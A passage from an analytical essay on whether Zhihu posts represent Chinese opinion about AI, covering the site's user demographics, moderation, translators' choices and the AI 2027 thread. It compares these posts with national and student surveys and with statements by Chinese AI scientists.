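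Only about 53 of the 372 Zhihu answers (14.2%) recommended doing anything about AI, compared with 63.5% of the WeChat articles. The most common advice on Zhihu was that people should adapt, for instance by learning to program. It made up 28.3% of the recommendations, or roughly 15 of them. Mao and Shi-Kupfer connect this advice to Chinese philosophy because one writer quoted Sun Tzu and another sounded Daoist, but 15 recommendations are too few to support a theory about culture.

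This study comes closer than any thread to showing common views on Zhihu, at least among people who wrote about AI ethics. But it ends almost two years before ChatGPT's release, when few of the people posting could have used a capable language model. China has since passed a strict law on personal data, and Zhihu stopped allowing anonymous posts in 2023. Users may also be better informed now. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that users rarely cited foreign sources, whereas people in the AI 2027 thread seemed to have read the English original and referred to Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and other prominent AI researchers.

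Mao and Shi-Kupfer do not discuss rivalry with the United States as a concern, and military uses of AI hardly came up on Zhihu. Some users probably began to worry about the rivalry only later, but the two sets of answers would have differed in any year, because one came from a search for "AI ethics" and the other from a question about AI 2027.

People who build AI in China may be less worried about superintelligence than Zhihu's amateurs were. Afra thinks that few Chinese founders believe in it, and that many use the term AGI to gain prestige or government subsidies. H, an engineer, agreed and could name only DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as a real believer. H's judgement is expert, but it is one person's view. H also deleted Zhihu soon after ChatGPT came out and spent the time on LessWrong, an English-language forum known for debates about AI risk. If others did the same, Zhihu has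 lost some of the people with the most to say about AI risk.

### What engineers and commentators think of American labs

Western analysts have mostly looked outside Zhihu for Chinese views of American labs and chip controls. ChinaTalk, for example, collected reactions to Amodei's interview from WeChat and Weibo. In the interview, Amodei had rated DeepSeek's models worst for safety and invited its researchers to work in the United States. One WeChat account replied that safety matters, but that people were using it as a shield for technological hegemony. Two months later, Zhihu users made much the same argument about AI 2027.

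Engineers were making a less political case against chip controls in private WeChat groups. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translates an essay by one of them, who thought the controls would delay some Chinese breakthroughs but couldn't stop them. The engineer argued that capital markets, supply chains and China's work on alternative hardware made AI too hard to contain. The engineer also thought DeepSeek had pushed known techniques to the limit without inventing a new kind of AI, and that any team with enough money and skill could have done the same. The essay was reportedly shared and praised a lot, but nobody has published a count.

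Opinions of Anthropic became harsher in February 2026, when the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax, of large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's output). The phrase "the thief crying thief" recurs in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, because Anthropic had itself trained on data scraped from the internet. But a column on the news site Guancha argued that Amodei fears powerful AI in anyone's hands, and pointed out that Anthropic had refused to give the American military unlimited use of Claude. ChinaTalk's mainland sources were again not from Zhihu. Zhihu users were following American labs that spring, judging by Zhihu Frontier's headlines, which included Anthropic's ban on the agent software OpenClaw and a jailbreak of Google's Gemma 4.

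The best recent example from Zhihu itself is a remark by Justin Wong of Moonshot in July 2025. People had been telling the company to give up on large models and make agent products. According to ChinaTalk, Wong replied that most such products "are nothing without Claude" and gave the example of Windsurf, a coding tool that had lost its access to Claude. Wong was making an expert judgement about how much agents depend on the underlying model, but it also suited Moonshot, which had just released its own model. Two months later, Anthropic restricted access for Chinese-controlled companies, which made this risk more serious for any that had built on Claude.

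Wong's colleague Liu Shaowei was open about the limits of this kind of expertise. Liu began an answer on K2 by admitting to having helped "deliver" the model and joked that all parents find their own baby the cutest. Liu, who worked on infrastructure, also warned that colleagues in pre-training might object to what the answer said about their work.

American companies now use Chinese models too. In the May 2026 ChinAI essay *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which cites no Zhihu posts, Ding criticised Anthropic's vision of a contest between American and Chinese AI. Ding called the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese AI system fanciful at best, and noted that Perplexity, an American startup, was offering subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

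## How far do Zhihu posts represent Chinese opinion?

Zhihu posts are a poor guide to what the Chinese public thinks about AI. They are a better guide to the arguments that young, educated people in Chinese cities are having. Four filters stand between Chinese opinion and someone who reads a Zhihu post in English:

1. Most people in China don't use Zhihu.
2. Few of its users answer any given question, and votes and software make some answers more visible than others.
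3. Moderators remove some posts, and authors leave things out.
4. A translator picks a few of the posts that remain.

Reading more threads doesn't solve the problem, because each filter favours certain people and views.

### Who uses Zhihu

Zhihu's 81 million monthly users would be about 6% of China's population. The true share could be a little lower, because the method in the *Annual Report 2024* may count someone twice if they have the app on both a phone and a tablet.

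Zhihu's users have long been younger and more urban than the country as a whole. According to China Internet Watch, 78.7% of them were under 30 in December 2020. More than half (52.6%) were in "tier 1" and "new tier 1" cities, the largest and richest, and another 21.2% were in the tier below. The remaining quarter or so were in smaller cities and the countryside.

Zhihu users are also much better educated than the Chinese population as a whole. *Reputational Self-Censorship* (Chen 2021), a study of political posts on Zhihu, cites company figures from 2017 in which 74% of users had been to college. Chen puts the share for the whole population at 6.4%. That figure probably leaves out shorter college courses, but the gap would still be very large if they were included.

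### Who answers and what gets upvoted

People who write answers differ from people who only read them. Chen collected every question under Zhihu's "politics" tag up to March 2016, along with all 511,137 answers. Of the writers who gave their sex, 73% were men. Fewer than a quarter gave their education, and 78% of those had been to college. The most common fields of work included the internet industry, software, higher education, law and finance. These figures are ten years old and concern politics, but the people who review AI models on Zhihu are probably at least as technical.

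Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of the social construction of knowledge*, found that Zhihu's answers come mostly from a large pool of occasional contributors. Chen's data are consistent with this finding, with about 185,000 identifiable authors writing 421,164 signed answers, an average of 2.3 each. This makes threads more varied, but occasional contributors still answer because they care about the question.

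Vote counts are less useful than they look because Zhihu shows an answer's upvotes but not its downvotes. An answer that half its readers disliked can look as popular as one that nearly everyone liked.

Afra also thinks Zhihu's design rewards showing off expertise more than finding the truth. In her interview with the engineer H, she said that confident pronouncements do well there, and that a man in his twenties with a degree from Tsinghua is "the chosen Zhihu golden child". She said that most of the rumours and bad memes in China's AI world start on the site, and that its debates sound rational but stay shallow. She added that the "industrial party" offers factories and self-sufficiency as the answer even to conflicts between men and women. She compared the site to 4chan, an American message board notorious for trolling.

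This is one writer's opinion, and she gave no figures to support it. Chen's data support the part about educated men, at least for politics before 2016, but they don't show whose answers got the votes. Nationalism on the site is easier to document. *The Comments of Chinese Zhihu Netizens on the U.S. Sanctions Against Huawei* examines nationalist narratives in a May 2020 discussion, just after Washington announced new sanctions. But a question about sanctions would attract nationalists on any Chinese site. The charge of shallowness doesn't fit the posts by Moonshot's engineers explaining how they designed K2.

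H replied that Zhihu fills the role of LessWrong in China, but only as a "least-worst option". In H's view, Weibo collapsed long ago and WeChat has no room for public debate, so Zhihu is the only place left for technical discussion. H complained mainly that nobody on Zhihu holds important people to account. Even famous researchers get contradicted on X, but H said that companies and local governments in China shield the leading names in AI from criticism. H added that Chinese teams announce breakthroughs on X because they get honest feedback there.

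H's reply is also an opinion, and it may be out of date because H had deleted Zhihu years earlier. The complaints about Huawei's chips show that Zhihu users do criticise powerful companies. But Afra and H could both be right. If China has no better public forum, foreign analysts have to read Zhihu even if much of it is bad.

### What moderation and self-censorship remove

In March 2018, Beijing's internet regulator ordered app stores to drop Zhihu for a week because the site had failed to remove "illicit information". TechNode (2018) reported that Zhihu announced stricter rules three days later. These allowed it to suspend comments or review them before publication, and it would use software and people to moderate the site. Chinese law also requires platforms to collect users' real names, so the company and the state can identify authors whose handles hide their names from other readers.

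It is hard to say how much Zhihu removes. In Chen's data, about 0.5% of signed answers were blank because a moderator had asked for a revision and the author hadn't made one. That is a minimum, since it misses answers that authors rewrote or that vanished altogether. Chen also describes those years as a lenient period for Zhihu.

Censors can remove some answers in a Zhihu thread and leave others. China Digital Times' *Uyghurs Adopting Han Children, Once Feted In Propaganda, Now Taboo Topic* describes a censored answer about Uyghur families who had taken in abandoned Han children. The answer may have offended because it recalled the one-child policy, or because its last line mentioned that government bureaus were avoiding the subject. The thread stayed up, along with some other politically pointed answers, so later readers could easily have thought it was complete.

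Posts can also disappear for reasons other than censorship. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* uses the word "censorship" only when the government asks a company to remove something and the company would suffer for refusing. It uses "content moderation" when a company enforces its own rules, such as a ban on advertisements for a rival. Outsiders usually can't tell which of the two happened.

Users also hold back because they fear how other people will react. Until 2023, Zhihu let users post individual answers anonymously, and 18% of the political answers in Chen's data were anonymous. Anonymity didn't protect users from the state, so Chen treated it as a sign that they feared insults, harassment or embarrassment. Users chose it more often when they discussed support for the regime, told personal stories or joined debates on divisive subjects that weren't politically sensitive. One user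 said they started posting anonymously after friends and former colleagues found an earlier answer.

Without the option to post anonymously, an engineer who wants to criticise an employer has to use their usual handle or keep quiet. Posting such criticism is now riskier, unless the handle is hard to trace.

These pressures probably distort political discussion of AI much more than technical discussion. Developers' complaints about Huawei's software stayed online for months, but an answer that took the coup in AI 2027 seriously might have been removed within a day.

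### What translators choose

Translators choose texts for different reasons. Ding picks ones that were enjoyable to read, ChinaTalk looked for insiders at Moonshot, and China Digital Times collects material that censors have deleted. Someone who knew Zhihu only through China Digital Times would overestimate how many of its users are dissidents, and ChinaTalk's readers might overestimate how many are leading engineers, even though the posts they read would be genuine.

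### The AI 2027 thread as an example

The thread on AI 2027 had 155,480 views. If each view came from a different person, the viewers would be about 0.2% of Zhihu's 81 million monthly users and roughly 0.01% of China's population. The real shares were lower because some people open a thread more than once.

Only about 36 people answered, one for every 4,300 views. They were not a random sample, and even a random sample of 36 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. In such a sample, a view held by half of all users could easily appear in as few as 12 answers or as many as 24.

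It is unclear whether moderators removed any answers, or what respondents left out of theirs. Zhihu locked the thread within three days, which may have kept out people who wanted to read the 71-page AI 2027 scenario first. The English-language study of the thread named five respondents and quoted or paraphrased a few others. A claim that "Chinese people think AI 2027 is anti-China propaganda" would rest on a handful of answers.

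### Does Zhihu repeat the official line?

*One Sentiment, Multiple Interpretations* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) gives good evidence that Zhihu's users don't simply repeat the government's views, despite the site's heavy moderation. The paper compares what Zhihu users and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote about the United States between 2011 and 2022.

For Zhihu, the researchers collected 215,708 answers under the tags for American politics, economy and society. They extracted up to three sentences on each side of every mention of the United States, including slang names for it, and used a small language model to discard passages that weren't really about the country. They then used a version of GPT-3.5, trained on hand-labelled examples, to classify the rest as positive, neutral or negative. Of about 151,000 passages, 76,116 (50%) were classified as negative.

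The *People's Daily* sample included all 3,548 articles with "the US" in the title. GPT-4o rated 1,909 of them (54%) as negative. Software then grouped the negative texts from both sources by topic, and Zhang closely read 607 Zhihu passages and 138 articles about race, gender and immigration.

The two percentages aren't comparable, even though they are similar. A newspaper article could count as negative just for reporting an American natural disaster, while a Zhihu passage had to express disapproval or doubt. The model that rated the Zhihu passages was also wrong in 28% of tests. The change over time and the content of the criticism are more informative.

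Zhihu users and the *People's Daily* both became more hostile to the United States, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it. The *People's Daily* borrowed Western liberals' criticisms of American society, such as its treatment of minorities, and blamed American democracy. Zhihu users often attacked liberals, mocking *baizuo* ("white left", a rude name for Western progressives) and blaming liberal elites and capitalism for America's decline. Some complained that policies such as affirmative action hurt Asians. Zhihu users also wrote about conflicts between the US and China, such as Taiwan, while the newspaper reported on high-level meetings and cooperation.

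Zhihu users therefore have political ideas of their own, some of which resemble American populism more than Chinese propaganda. But they differed from the party over why America is in decline, which is a fairly safe subject for disagreement. The study can't show whether users felt free to side with the United States against their own government. Zhang and Zhou collected most of the posts in December 2022, so they missed many that censors or users had already deleted. They also note that censorship had grown stricter since 2019.

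The study is relevant to the AI 2027 thread, although it isn't about AI either. Users who called the scenario biased against China may have formed that view independently of state media.

### What surveys, interviews and speeches can answer

Other kinds of evidence can answer questions that Zhihu can't.

| Evidence | Whose views it covers | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Zhihu thread | People who chose to answer | What arguments are people making? |
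| National survey | Adults across China | How common is an attitude? |
| Survey of elite students | Students at two top universities | What might future officials and researchers think? |
| Interview | One person | Why does this person hold a view? |
| Scientists' speeches and papers | Prominent researchers | What are influential experts telling people in China? |

The best recent national figures come from a survey led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Interviewers visited homes in 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025 and got 10,294 valid responses from people aged 18 to 70. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) reports the results on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, respondents rated the benefits of AI 4.97 and its risks 4.50. Their willingness to accept 11 uses of AI averaged 4.58, ranging from 5.66 for household robots to 3.96 for virtual companions.

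These averages suggest mild optimism, but they exclude everyone who answered "do not know" to key questions. That was more than a third of the sample, and people who are unsure about such questions rarely write Zhihu answers. Of the 6,617 respondents who remained, 89.5% had at least a high school degree, a far higher share than among Chinese adults in general, so the averages may also overrepresent educated people.

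People who knew more about AI tended to see both more benefits and more risks. If the same is true of Zhihu's users, their posts will express stronger hopes and fears than most people in China have. But the risk score doesn't measure how many people fear superintelligence, because it averages eight questions on subjects such as job losses, privacy and bias.

The students in another survey are closer to Zhihu's core users. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports the answers of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024. They were more optimistic about AI's benefits than worried about its harms, and they ranked AI low as a threat to human existence. The Zhihu users in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's earlier sample tended to be more worried than optimistic. Opinion may have changed in between, but the students were also answering a questionnaire, while the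 Zhihu users had chosen to write about AI ethics, a subject that attracts people who are worried.

An interviewer can ask people to explain themselves, which a reader of an old Zhihu post usually can't. But the interviewer also chooses whom to ask and what to print. Afra interviewed H after finding H unusually thoughtful on a tour of Shenzhen, and she describes the result as an edited article, not a transcript.

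Scientists' public statements are useful for a different reason: some of the scientists run large laboratories or advise the state. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three of them. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but later said it was better to build stronger defences than to slow AI down. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, thinks safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

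Most of these statements were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been meant to impress foreigners. Scientists avoid contradicting the party, but they have some freedom on questions it hasn't settled. The three are not typical of Chinese scientists, since they were chosen for the essay partly because they are among the most outspoken on safety. Zhang is also chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells AI security products.
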